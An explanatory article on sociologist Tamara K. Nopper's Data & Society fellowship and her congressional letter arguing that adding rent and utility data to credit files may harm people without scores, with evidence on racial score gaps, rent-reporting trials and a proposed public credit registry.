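# Tamara K. Nopper's Data &amp; Society fellowship and her work on credit scoring and race

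## The fellowship and the credit scoring system Nopper studied

Tamara K. Nopper is a sociologist at Rhode Island College whose subjects include credit scoring, the racial wealth gap, policing and surveillance. In 2021–22 she was a race and technology faculty fellow at Data & Society, an independent research institute in New York that studies the social effects of automation and data-centric technology. Her main written work from that year, *Credit Scoring and the Risk of Inclusion*, is a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The institute's website dates it February 2020, but that must be a mistake, because Nopper was responding to a hearing held on October 27, 2021. She wrote for people who already knew how American credit scores work, who lacks a score, and how much scores differ by race.

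Nopper earned her doctorate at Temple University and is now an associate professor, according to Rhode Island College. Her earlier research was on immigrant entrepreneurship, minority business development and ethnic banking. She had begun working on credit scoring before the fellowship. The Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies' *Tamara K. Nopper* page lists work on the subject for the think tank Data for Progress from August 2020. She also edited a book of writings by Mariame Kaba, an organizer for the abolition of prisons and policing. After the fellowship, she became a senior researcher on Data & Society's labor team, and the institute's *Tamara K. Nopper* page now describes her as an affiliate.

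Data & Society's *Call for 2020-2021 Faculty Fellows*, which covered the 2021–22 year despite its title, set an application deadline of December 16, 2020. The institute would take two academics of any rank and discipline for ten months from September 1, 2021. Each would get a $25,000 stipend and up to $5,000 for project costs, and would give the institute at least two days a week. The institute discouraged applications from academics who wanted a quiet year to work on a book. Fellows had to join or lead a monthly reading group and produce something for the institute, such as a report, a video series or an event with a blog post. The institute suggested several questions to applicants, including how race becomes "a salient category in data-driven systems."

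According to Data & Society's *Announcing Our Next Director of Research; Search for 2022-24 Role*, Sareeta Amrute conceived the cohort and stayed on to direct it after stepping down as the institute's director of research, a post she had held since January 2019. The other fellow was Chaz Arnett, a law professor at the University of Maryland and former public defender. He and Nopper held joint events. According to Data & Society's *Chaz Arnett*, his project was about how criminal law affects the relationship between racial capitalism (profit built on racial inequality) and surveillance capitalism (profit built on collecting personal data).

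### How a score works and what it costs

Three for-profit companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep most US credit records. These credit bureaus gather information from lenders and compile a credit report on each borrower. The report lists the person's loans and credit cards, the balances and limits, payments 30, 60 or 90 days late, recent applications for credit, debts sent to collection agencies, and public records such as bankruptcies. A credit score is a number calculated from that report to predict whether the borrower will fall behind or default.

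To build a credit scoring system, an analyst compares many past borrowers who repaid with those who did not, and uses statistics to find which features of their earlier records were associated with default. The analyst gives each feature a weight and uses the weights to turn a new applicant's report into a number. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) traces the technique to a 1941 analysis of installment loans by a doctoral student, David Durand. Lenders mostly ignored it. In the late 1950s, the company Fair Isaac offered to build scoring systems for 50 banks and finance companies, and only one replied.

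Some early systems used race openly. In one example from Kiviat, an applicant got 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and 0 for being Black. Such practices lasted into the early 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its amendments outlawed the use of race, and regulators came to treat statistical scoring as a safeguard against the prejudices of loan officers.

Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose FICO score in 1989. Such scores draw only on credit bureau data, so they leave out the income and occupation that lenders used to take from application forms. Kiviat thinks this made it easier to see a score as a record of people's behavior rather than their social position. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored buyer of mortgages, told lenders that it would use FICO scores to classify loans, and scoring became standard in home lending almost immediately. The three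 credit bureaus set up a competitor, VantageScore, in 2006. FICO remains dominant, at least by its own account. myFICO's *Get the credit score auto lenders use* reports that 90% of top lenders use FICO scores.

Both companies keep their exact formulas secret, but the inputs are public. VantageScore 4.0 runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers, and predicts whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on any debt within two years. Its inputs are payment history, the share of available credit in use, total balances, the age and type of accounts, recent applications and new accounts, and the amount of credit still available. It does not use a borrower's race, income, address or age.

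Lenders once used scores mainly to accept or refuse people. From the late 1980s they increasingly used them to set prices as well, lending to riskier customers at higher rates. For a loan with fixed monthly payments, the payment is

M = Pr / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. Take a used-car loan of $28,000 over 68 months, close to the average in Experian's *Auto Loan Rates and Financing for 2026* (2026). Borrowers in the "prime" band paid 8.81% a year on average in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing by 12 gives r = 0.00734, and the formula gives a payment of about $525. "Subprime" borrowers paid 19.10%, so r = 0.01592 and the payment is $677. The subprime buyer pays $152 more every month and about $10,400 more by the end, for the same car.

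| Score band | Average used-car rate | Monthly payment on $28,000 | Total interest over 68 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super prime (781–850) | 6.29% | $491 | $5,358 |
| Prime (661–780) | 8.81% | $525 | $7,669 |
| Near prime (601–660) | 13.93% | $598 | $12,644 |
| Subprime (501–600) | 19.10% | $677 | $18,036 |

The score does not account for all of that difference. Lenders also consider income, other debts and the vehicle. FICO notes that car lenders often use a special version of its score with its own scale, while Experian's bands are based on VantageScore. Buyers with low scores also don't usually take out the same loans as other buyers. Experian's average used-car payments are fairly close, at $528 for prime borrowers and $567 for subprime ones. Over 68 months, though, paying $528 at the prime rate would repay a loan of about $28,200, while paying $567 at the subprime rate would repay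 only about $23,450. Much of the penalty for a low score is therefore that the buyer gets a cheaper car.

### Who has no score

Some adults have no credit score. A person is credit invisible if none of the three bureaus has a credit record on them, and credit unscorable if a record exists but is too thin or too old to produce a score. Lenders tend to treat a missing score as high risk and turn the applicant down. Nopper cited estimates from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, that 26 million adults were invisible and 19 million were unscorable. Together they made up almost a fifth of adults, and Black and Latino adults were more likely than white or Asian adults to be among them.

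Those figures came from a 2015 CFPB report and described December 2010, so they were already 11 years old at the hearing. They were also wrong, though Nopper could not have known it, because the agency did not publish a correction until June 2025. In that correction, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) explain that the original data left out every record that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The 2015 report also made a smaller error in the opposite direction, counting people as having a credit record when their files held only lenders' inquiries.

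| | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit invisible | 25.9 million (11.0%) | 13.5 million (5.8%) | 7.0 million (2.7%) |
| Unscorable | about 19 million (8.3%) | 29.7 million (12.7%) | about 25 million (9.8%) |
| Both | about 45 million | about 43 million | about 32 million |

The correction halves the number of credit-invisible people but barely changes the number without a score. About 12 million adults whom the CFPB had described as having no credit bureau file did have one, and the records missing from the old data were mainly collections and closed accounts. So for many of these people, the bureaus had too little information to calculate a score but may well have had a record of an unpaid bill. By 2020 both groups had shrunk, and 87.5% of adults had a score.

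The CFPB's new count of adults without a credit file is still somewhat uncertain. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) matched individuals to one major bureau's files and found that about 9% of 30-year-olds and 7% of 50-year-olds had no file in 2020, well above the CFPB's 2.7%. They looked for each person's file by Social Security number, whereas the CFPB subtracts the number of credit records from the number of adults, so any duplicate records that survive its filters lower its result. The CFPB has not yet published corrected figures by race. Among 35-year-olds whose race they could observe, Bakker and colleagues found that 96% of white people had a score in 2020, compared with 93% of Black and Hispanic people and 89% of American Indians and Alaska Natives. These gaps are small compared with the racial gaps in the scores themselves.

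### Scores, repayment and race

In 2020 the average VantageScore was 719 for white Americans, 621 for Black Americans, 670 for Hispanic Americans, 641 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and 745 for Asian Americans. Bakker and colleagues also give a second set of averages, 701 for white people and 601 for Black people. The gap between the Black and white averages is about 100 points in both sets, and the gap between medians is nearly 140. The Black median is 604 in one tabulation, above the subprime cutoff, and 581 in the other, below it, while the white median is well within the prime range. The gap is 97 points at age 30 and still 92 at age 60. Family income in childhood accounts for only part of it. Black adults whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income have about the same average score as white adults whose parents were at the 25th.

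Earlier studies had mostly found smaller gaps, because credit files do not record race. Researchers had to guess it from zip codes or study mortgage applicants, whose race the law requires lenders to report and who have better credit than most people. Bakker and colleagues, a team from the Census Bureau and several universities, linked credit records to census forms and federal tax returns for more than 25 million people. The credit records covered every fourth year from 2004 to 2020, so the team could check whether a person with a given score in 2016 fell 90 or more days behind on a debt by 2020.

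With those data they could ask whether scores are biased, which turns out to depend on what one means by bias. One standard is calibration: people with the same score should default equally often, whatever group they belong to. If Y = 1 means that a person falls seriously behind, S is the score and R the person's race, a calibrated score satisfies, at every value s,

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, R = Black) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, R = white).

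Bakker and colleagues found that Black borrowers with a score of 650 repaid less reliably than white borrowers with the same score. Among those aged 35 to 42, 61% of Black borrowers fell seriously behind in the next four years, compared with 52% of Hispanic, 47% of white and 39% of Asian borrowers. If the formula marked Black borrowers down unfairly in this sense, they would have repaid more reliably than white borrowers with the same score. Instead, the scores understated the racial difference in repayment. If a formula could use the predictive information in race, and repayment stayed the same, the gap between average Black and white scores would grow from about 100 points to about 130. The team got similar results with its own prediction formula, so the pattern seems to come from what credit files contain rather than a quirk of VantageScore. It may not hold for every kind of loan, since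 earlier work by Blattner and Nelson found no such miscalibration among borrowers at the margin of getting a mortgage, perhaps because mortgage lenders use more information than the score.

The other standard, balance, is met if the people in each group who went on to repay had the same average score beforehand.

E[S | Y = 0, R = Black] = E[S | Y = 0, R = white]

Here the scores are biased against Black borrowers. Among people with no serious delinquency over the four years, Black people's starting scores were about 70 points lower than white people's, and Hispanic people's were 39 points lower. Among people with no late payment on record between 1997 and 2020, Black borrowers' 2012 scores were still about 13 points lower than white borrowers'. Payment history cannot explain a difference between people who always paid on time, so the remaining gap must come from other inputs, such as balances,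 the share of credit in use or the age of accounts.

One score can fail both tests in opposite directions because the tests measure different things, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a score has only two values. In every group, 60% of people with a low score default, as do 10% of people with a high score, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Group A has 20 low scorers and 80 high scorers, while group B has 60 and 40. In group A, 80 people repay, and 8 of them, or one in ten, had a low score. In group B, 60 people repay, and 24 of them, or four in ten, had a low score. A reliable payer in group B is therefore four times as likely as one in group A to face subprime prices, even though a given score indicates the same default risk in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that when groups default at different rates, no score can meet both standards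 unless it predicts perfectly.

A racial gap in credit scores can arise because the formula predicts repayment inaccurately, or because it accurately reflects differences in repayment that have causes outside the formula. The evidence on calibration strongly supports the second explanation. By age 25, 69% of Black Americans have a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report, compared with 31% of white Americans. Most of these delinquencies are on credit cards, student loans and bills in collection.

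Low credit scores may also help cause the delinquencies they predict, because they make loans more expensive and so harder to repay. Bakker and colleagues leave measuring that effect to future work. They doubt that loan terms explain much of the gap, because it appears so early and on products with fairly standard terms.

Nopper mainly criticizes the inequality that a credit score measures. She argues that paying bills on time depends on wealth, wages and a racially unequal labor market, so a formula that rewards punctual payment turns those inequalities into higher prices. She makes this argument about adding rent and utility payments to credit files, but it applies equally to the loans and cards already in them. She also calls the system biased, borrowing the title of an earlier congressional hearing, and objects that nobody outside the companies can audit the formulas, but she does not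 argue that scores overstate the risk of lending to Black borrowers. The calibration results therefore do not contradict her argument about inequality, and the balance results support it, because they show that reliable Black borrowers have lower scores than equally reliable white ones.

Her account of the causes is less well supported. When Bakker and colleagues controlled for more than a decade of each person's income, they could explain only 30% of the racial gap in repayment, and adding measures of wealth left the rest unchanged. They also cite an experiment in which giving people $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on delinquency. Where people grew up mattered more. The team compared children whose families moved between counties at different ages and found that each extra year in a county where people repay their debts makes a child more likely to repay as an adult,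 even at the same adult income. The effect depends on the repayment habits of the child's own racial group in that county, and the team estimates that the racial gap would largely disappear if Black and white children grew up in counties without one. This is still inherited disadvantage, as Nopper argues, but higher wages alone would probably not remove it.

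## How more data could help or harm people without credit scores

The House Committee on Financial Services invited Nopper to write her letter. The hearing was a regular review of the CFPB, and the only witness was the agency's new director, Rohit Chopra. Maxine Waters, the committee's chairwoman, submitted the letter for the record, and it begins on page 90 of the committee's printed version, *Bringing Consumer Protection Back* (2022). Data & Society republished the letter, probably in February 2022, the date that the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies gives in its list of her work.

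The letter is about alternative data, which is information that credit files have not traditionally held, such as rent, utility and phone payments, bank account histories and social media activity. Politicians in both parties wanted to add some of this information to credit reports to help people without scores. Nopper thought doing so might leave some of those people worse off.

### The case for more data

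Someone denied a loan for lack of a credit score may have paid the rent and electricity bill on time for ten years, but most credit reports have not included those payments. In *Alternative Data and the Future of Credit Scoring*, Nopper (2020) quotes Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, who argued that a decade of on-time utility payments should help a family get a home. As a presidential candidate in 2019, Kamala Harris made a similar proposal to narrow the racial gap in home ownership.

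The Kansas City Fed economist Toh (2026) explains in *Building Credit with Rent Data* that rent typically reached the credit bureaus only when a collection agency reported a debt. A tenant could therefore already lose points for unpaid rent but gain none for paying it. Supporters of alternative data can reasonably say that they are correcting a one-sided record, and that the bureaus already had some information about the people they want to help.

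In *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, Cuttino describes people without credit scores turning to fringe lenders that neither require a score nor help build one, so borrowing from them does not help people qualify for bank loans. Having no score also affects more than loans, because landlords, utilities and employers increasingly consider creditworthiness.

The best evidence that more data can help comes from *Invisible Primes*, a study of a large US online lender that considers applicants' education and employment. The lender approved 15–30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models would have rejected, and offered them lower rates. The main beneficiaries had low scores and little credit history but were unlikely to default. The researchers also found that getting more credit improved borrowers' later finances. But education can be a proxy for race. A lender could, for instance,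 mark down graduates of historically Black colleges without asking applicants' race.

### Nopper's reply

Nopper's main example is a late utility bill. A utility company may let a customer pay late without cutting off the power. If the company starts reporting payments to a credit bureau, the same late bill becomes a delinquency that lenders can see. She used the example in her 2020 report, crediting it to a 2014 consumer finance primer, *Data & Civil Rights*. In a later podcast interview, Convergence's *The Corporations Grading Your Every Financial Move with Tamara K. Nopper*, she extended it to landlords who give tenants a month's grace. She also suggested that reporting schemes might make companies record late payments more strictly.

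This harm can occur even when the data is accurate and the formula isn't prejudiced, because information about a late payment moves from a relationship where it was tolerable to one where it counts against the customer. Nopper also asks what would happen to people who dispute a charge, since a payment withheld on principle could look much like one the customer couldn't afford.

A family short of money has to decide which bill can wait, and it makes sense to delay paying the company least likely to cut off service. Alternative data would expose that decision to lenders. Nopper worries that poor people would then face a higher standard of financial behavior than everyone else.

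People without credit scores might also have little say in whether more data is added to their credit files. Nopper cites Chi Chi Wu, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, who urged Congress to consider consumer consent before expanding credit files. Toh notes that most landlords can legally report a tenant's rent without the tenant's agreement, although they have to inform the tenant.

Nopper uses "compulsory visibility" to describe a situation in which people must expose more of their lives to take part in an existing system. A "visibility penalty" is the harm that may follow when that system is discriminatory and has more information about them. She connects both to a long history of surveillance and punishment of Black Americans. Either can occur without the other, since someone could be forced into a credit file and benefit from it, or volunteer and regret it. In the letter,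 she raises the penalty as a question and does not estimate how many people it would harm.

Nopper's argument seems to conflict with her own statement that lenders almost always reject people without scores. If they do, a bad score will rarely cost those people a loan they would otherwise have gotten. The penalty must fall mainly on people who already have a score, or in settings where a blank record is better than a bad one. Wu told a congressional task force that such settings exist, and rental housing is the clearest example. Many landlords refuse anyone with a record of late rent, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022).

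### One household under three reporting rules

A hypothetical household with no credit record gets 24 monthly electricity bills over two years and pays 22 of them on time. It pays the other two 40 days late, after one adult loses some shifts. The company keeps the power on and never involves a debt collector. The household then applies for a car loan and an apartment, and the lender uses a score that counts utility bills.

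| Reporting rule | What the credit report contains | Car loan | Apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting | Nothing | No score, so the lender probably refuses | No sign of late payment |
| Positive-only reporting | 22 payments on time, two gaps | A score based on good payments, so a better chance | A good record, though the landlord may wonder about the gaps |
| Full reporting | 22 payments on time, two late | A lower score, so perhaps a refusal or a high interest rate | Two late payments, so perhaps a refusal |

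The household pays the same 92% of its bills on time in all three cases. Under full reporting, the two late bills could matter a great deal because payment history makes up 35–40% of a credit score, and a missed payment does more damage when the file contains little else.

Full reporting may still be no worse than having no score when applying for the car loan, but it could easily be worse when applying for the apartment, which is the clearest example of the visibility penalty. A household that started with one credit card and a passable score could lose out on both the loan and the apartment.

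Positive-only reporting removes most of the danger, especially if people can choose whether to join, but they may still feel compelled to. Suppose that 80 out of 100 tenants always pay on time, about the share in Toh's survey data, and 20 do not. If nobody reports rent, a tenant with a blank record has a one in five chance of being a late payer. If 60 of the punctual tenants sign up for reporting and all the late payers stay out, the tenants with blank records are 20 punctual payers and 20 late payers, and the chance rises to one in two. Landlords then have reason to distrust a blank record, so the remaining punctual tenants have to sign up to avoid suspicion, even though reporting is voluntary. The US is still far from that point, because only 13% of renters had their rent reported in 2025, according to a TransUnion survey that Toh cites.

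### Digital character and social media scores

Nopper's interest in the subject began with less conventional data than electricity bills. She spoke at Future Perfect, a gathering on speculative futures for artists, scientists and others. Data & Society held it in June 2017 and June 2018, according to its *Future Perfect* (2018), so her talk came at least three years before the letter. In *Alternative Data, Credit Scoring, and Financial Freedom*, Nopper argued that companies such as FICO present credit as a matter of personal responsibility and use that idea to justify collecting more data about people. They could even promote the extra surveillance as a remedy for discrimination.

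Nopper's chapter in *Captivating Technology*, a 2019 book edited by Ruha Benjamin, is about "digital character," her term for a profile built from online data and used to judge whether someone is reliable, hardworking and moral, and even whether they choose the right relationships. In her 2020 report, she gave examples from a *Mother Jones* story. The lender LendUp reportedly checked how many friends applicants had on Facebook and Twitter and how often they interacted. Neo, a start-up, examined applicants' LinkedIn contacts to guess how quickly they would find work after a layoff.

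Nopper was already thinking about visibility as a harm. Eveleth's *Credit Scores Could Soon Get Even Creepier and More Biased* quotes her on immigrants without bank accounts: "Coming out of the shadows also means becoming more visible and more trackable."

One objection is that social media scoring never became common in the US. Rieke, in *Don't let the hype over “social media scores” distract you*, calls such scores "pretty much a myth." Rieke worked at Upturn, a group that studies technology and inequality, and had earlier enforced consumer protection laws. Facebook had banned developers from using its data to approve loans or set interest rates, and LinkedIn had a similar policy. Social networks did not want the legal duties of a credit bureau, and lenders who used an untested score risked breaking discrimination law. Rieke also thought social media data added very little when a lender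 already had ordinary credit data. Douglas Merrill, who ran the credit technology company ZestFinance, told Eveleth, "It doesn't work in credit, and it's just plain creepy."

Merrill's point about prediction does not apply to all online data. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues studied more than 250,000 observations of the traces people leave by visiting or registering on a website. Those traces predicted default at least as well as credit bureau scores, and about equally well for people with and without scores. Lenders who use them can draw conclusions from behavior that has no obvious connection to debt, though they are not judging anyone's friendships.

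Rieke seems to have been right about social media, and the examples of digital character that Nopper gave in 2020 now look like a poor guide to American lending. But her letter relies little on those examples, mentioning social media only briefly and basing its argument on utility bills and rent. The credit bureaus' own alternative data is also more mundane. *Discussion of “Borrowers in the Shadows”* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) lists products from all three bureaus that cover payday loans, car title loans and rent-to-own deals, which traditional credit reports omit. A lender can use these products to find a reliable payer with no ordinary credit history, or to find debts that the applicant would have preferred to hide.

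### Who gains and who loses

Rent reporting is the best test of Nopper's argument because researchers have run a randomized trial of it. The evidence on utility bills is less direct. FinRegLab's *Utility, Telecommunications, and Rental Data in Underwriting Credit*, written with the Urban Institute, concludes that such data is "not a panacea" but could help many people if companies develop it carefully.

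The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, recruited 269 renters from six subsidized housing developments in 2021 and 2022. It randomly assigned them to have their rent reported either immediately or after a wait, which GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must Have Amenity for Credit Conscious Renters* (2025) gives as four months. Every participant had volunteered, and landlords reported only on-time payments.

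Reporting rent payments made renters 12 percentage points more likely to have a credit score, according to *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters* (Harati, 2025). If the two groups compared were about the same size, that is roughly 16 more people with a score. Reporting also seemed to make a near-prime score 25% more likely, but it had no significant effect on reaching a prime score.

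At average used-car rates, crossing from subprime to near prime cuts the payment on a $28,000 loan by about $79 a month, provided that the lender uses one of the newer scores that count rent. However, the trial was small and short, and it overlapped with pandemic aid to renters. It also could not have detected the visibility penalty that worries Nopper most, because participation was voluntary and nobody reported late payments. The trial is good evidence that a voluntary scheme that reports only on-time payments helps some people get a score, but it provides no evidence that full reporting is safe.

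Toh's estimates cover both kinds of reporting. She used a 2024 Federal Reserve survey to sort American renters by how they rated their own credit and whether they had fallen behind on rent. She also separated renters with unmet credit needs, such as those who had been denied credit or had borrowed from a payday lender. The figures below are projections from survey answers, and Toh treats the share of renters whom reporting would noticeably affect as an upper limit.

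| Type of renter | Share of all renters | Share of renters with unmet credit needs | Likely effect of positive-only reporting | Likely effect of full reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or no score, no late rent | 43% | 48% | Relatively large gain | Relatively large gain |
| Low or no score, some late rent | 17% | 31% | Modest gain | Smaller gain or a loss |
| High score | 40% | 21% | Little change | Little change, perhaps a loss for the few with late rent |

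Under full reporting, about five renters would stand to gain substantially for every two whose late rent would put them at risk. Among renters with unmet credit needs, the ratio is only about three to two, so the people who most want credit are also the most exposed to the penalty for late rent. This is close to what Nopper feared, although even in this group more people are likely to gain than are at risk, and not everyone at risk would lose.

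Turner and Walker (2019) found similar results using actual rent records. In *Potential Impacts of Credit Reporting Public Housing Rental Payment Data*, they fed public housing tenants' payments into two scoring formulas, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. More tenants got a score, and more got a good one, but some tenants' scores fell. Toh reports that Turner and Walker found full reporting could sharply lower the scores of tenants who had fallen behind, while positive-only reporting could substantially raise them.

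Even people who benefit may not gain much access to credit. In the studies that Toh reviews, many renters still had subprime scores after positive-only reporting. She thinks many of them really were risky borrowers, so better information could not make them look safe. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, of Cuttino's article is also cautious about alternative data. The reviewer sees some promise in payments that credit bureaus do not track, but thinks the models are not great predictors and that asking unscored borrowers for more information has its own risks.

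Toh does not divide her estimates by race, so they don't show whether Black renters would gain or lose overall. Black and Hispanic renters have more to gain because their scores tend to be lower, but they are also more likely to have fallen behind on rent. In September 2020, about one in four Black and Asian renters and one in five Latino renters said they were behind, compared with one in nine white renters, according to NCLC. That was during the pandemic, but NCLC also cites an Urban Institute finding that 45% of Black renters had missed a payment or paid late at least once in a year. Full reporting would let the next landlord see those missed and late payments. NCLC warns that it could help some better-off people get credit while making other renters homeless, and a better chance of getting a car loan would do little to make up for losing a home.

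## Who profits from credit scoring, and whether to replace or abolish it

The second half of Nopper's letter is about the companies that sell credit data. Lenders pay for reports and scores, and the people described in them cannot switch to another company. Nopper quoted Wu's warning that giving the bureaus more data "only increases the oligopoly power of these three companies." She also suspected that sellers of scores talked about inclusion partly to take customers from each other.

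### Competition in the name of inclusion

Her example was the Credit Score Competition Act of 2017. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage buyers, relied on an old FICO score that ignored rent, utility and phone payments. Tim Scott and a Democratic senator, Mark Warner, introduced the bill to make them consider other scores. VantageScore, the credit bureaus' own scoring company, supported it. Its president, Barrett Burns, said competition would "improve fairness, transparency, and inclusiveness."

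Nopper replied that a second score would do little to change a secretive, for-profit industry. But a bill can help both a company and the people it is supposed to benefit. The NAACP and the National Fair Housing Alliance, neither of which sold scores, also backed the bill. Nopper noted their support in her 2020 report but not in the letter.

The bill's main idea became law in 2018 as part of a broader banking act, but it took eight years to reach borrowers. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, gives the timeline in *Credit Scores* (2026). In October 2022, it approved VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO score, 10T, both of which can take rent payments into account. After several delays, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting VantageScore from a limited group of lenders in April 2026, and from all approved lenders on September 9. Lenders can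 still use the old FICO score, but they will have to wait for FICO 10T. The agency plans to fully adopt it in September 2028, according to Rodriguez's *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (2026).

Lenders have switched quickly. VantageScore says lenders used its score for 5% of the mortgages that the two companies packaged into securities in September 2026 and more than 20% in October. Finkelstein (2026) reports in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* that the three largest lenders all offer it.

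The price of a score has come under pressure too. Equifax will charge $1 for VantageScore 4.0 through 2027, according to Nunes (2026), in *Equifax holds $1 VantageScore 4.0 price through 2027*. FICO said in October that it would hold its wholesale mortgage price at $10 for lenders in its preferred program, according to Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*. Bolivar also reports that Bill Pulte, the FHFA's director, accuses FICO of raising its price by 1,800% since 2020. Brokers were paying more than $200 in January for a set of credit reports from all three bureaus, Bolivar adds, so the score is a fairly small part of that bill.

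A lender that chooses VantageScore must still request it from all three bureaus, so the bureaus get paid for their reports whichever score the lender uses. They also have a stake in VantageScore. This is good evidence for Nopper's view of who benefits. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* notes that FICO has responded by offering to sell scores directly to mortgage lenders, bypassing the bureaus. Sinnock (2026), in *Pulte*, reports that Pulte has also criticized the bureaus, calling them "cartel-like", and was considering requiring two reports instead of three. The bureaus' trade group replied that they operate legally and that three reports protect the industry.

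It is harder to tell whether more people can now get a mortgage, though officials present the change that way. In FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*, Housing Secretary Scott Turner welcomed it on behalf of "creditworthy borrowers who may have been overlooked." The lender United Wholesale Mortgage says it has seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 get a VantageScore of 708, which can change their fees and eligibility. Rocket Mortgage says borrowers who saved money with VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing.

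Some of those savings come from a change in the rules. Until October, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the borrower's fees, so a 708 counted as 688. Now the same borrower's score counts as 708. Lenders can also choose between the scores loan by loan, which gives them a reason to use whichever produces the better terms. Rocket's average covers only people who got a mortgage and saved on it, so it cannot show how many others would have been turned away under the old score. The new score also can't do much for a tenant whose landlord never reports the rent.

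### Regulation and a public credit registry

Nopper proposed three remedies, each more ambitious than the last: stronger regulation, a public credit registry and an economy that does not need credit scores.

For the first, she supported the Comprehensive Consumer Credit Reporting Reform Act. The bill would have made errors easier to dispute, given people free access to their scores, restricted the reporting of medical debt and limited employers' use of credit checks. It would also have strengthened federal oversight of scoring formulas and ordered a study of alternative data. The House had passed an earlier version in January 2020, according to a staff memo for the House Financial Services Committee's *A Biased, Broken System* (2021).

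For the second, she preferred a plan from Demos, a left-leaning think tank. Traub, in *A Biased, Broken System*, her testimony to the same hearing, describes a registry inside the CFPB that would replace the private bureaus over seven years:

1. From the day the registry opens, every company that reports to a private bureau must report to the registry as well. Borrowers can immediately stop companies from sending their data to the private bureaus.
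2. For seven years, lenders can use either source, but they cannot penalize borrowers who have left the private system.
3. After that, lenders can use only the registry's data.

The registry would publish its scoring formula and design it to reduce racial disparities. Late payments would stay on file for four years instead of seven. Rent, utility and bank account data would count only if the borrower opted in. Employers, landlords and insurers would have no access to the files, and lenders would need the borrower's permission.

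Those last rules address much of Nopper's concern about alternative data. A landlord who never sees a late electricity bill cannot turn a family away because of it. People might still feel compelled to opt in, as with voluntary rent reporting. Nopper wanted more research on which data, if any, a registry could include without creating a visibility penalty.

Traub also expected the registry to predict repayment more accurately than the private bureaus while reducing racial disparities. Those aims partly conflict, because the 2025 research on scores and repayment found that current scores already understate the racial difference in default. New data could help lenders recognize reliable Black borrowers whom current formulas score too low, but past some point, narrowing the racial gap in scores would make them less accurate. Traub's rule against using data from "any other private source" could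 also, if read strictly, stop online lenders from finding good borrowers whom ordinary scores miss.

Banks and conservatives objected for other reasons. In *CBA Opposes National Credit Reporting Agency Act*, the Consumer Bankers Association questioned whether the country needed a government credit agency and warned that one could make credit less affordable. The National Taxpayers Union's *Ahead of House Hearing on Credit Reporting, NTU Writes in Opposition* called the plan a government takeover of credit information. A critic of surveillance might share some of that unease, since the registry would put nearly every borrower's payment history in one federal database. Traub's safeguard is a rule against sharing the data with other agencies, but a later Congress could repeal the rule.

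Bernie Sanders proposed a registry in his presidential campaign, and Joe Biden adopted the Demos plan, according to Fortune (2020). The version before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Credit Reporting Agency Act* (2021), was weaker. This discussion draft would have set up the registry as an alternative to the private bureaus, leaving them in business. Neither the draft nor the broader reform bill became law.

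Congress has since been considering changes in the opposite direction. In April 2026 the House committee discussed a bill to abolish punitive damages and cap other damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main federal law on credit files. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) testified against it, saying the CFPB had received 5 million complaints about the three bureaus in 2025. In 2020 the agency handled about 315,000 complaints about credit and consumer reporting. More complaints don't necessarily mean more errors, but the increase makes it hard to argue that the bureaus need less accountability.

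### What voters thought in 2020

Nopper's 2020 report included a Data for Progress survey of likely voters, conducted online on July 24 and 25 of that year. The text gives a sample of 1,318, while the tables show a weighted total of 1,367. The percentages below combine strong and moderate support.

| Proposal | All | Black respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add rent, utility and phone payments to credit reports | 56% | 43% | 58% |
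| Add social media activity | 26% | 36% | 24% |
| Leave medical debt out | 61% | 57% | 63% |
| Publish how scores are calculated | 68% | 50% | 71% |
| Create a public credit registry | 57% | 49% | 60% |

Only 184 of the weighted respondents were Black, so their percentages have a margin of error of at least seven points. The six-point gap on medical debt could easily be chance, but the gaps on rent data and on publishing the formulas are probably real. Black voters, whom politicians often describe as the beneficiaries of rent reporting, were less enthusiastic about it than white voters. That fits Nopper's suspicion that visibility has different risks for different people. Black voters' greater openness to the use of social media data fits it less well, although more of them opposed that use than supported it.

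Nopper warned policymakers not to use the survey to justify alternative data. Both questions about it included supporters' view that it would help people with little or no credit history, and neither mentioned a risk. She thought respondents might just have been expressing concern for people the system shuts out. Her warning applies equally to the registry result, which she liked, because that question described a "more transparent" system without for-profit companies and left out the objections to a government database.

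### An economy without credit scores

Nopper had ended her 2020 report by asking whether credit scoring needed to exist at all. In the letter, she endorsed the registry, then raised eliminating credit scoring as "another possibility to consider." Her employer, Rhode Island College, described the idea more boldly in a piece titled *In Remarks to U.S. House Committee, RIC Prof. Proposes Abolishing Credit Scoring*.

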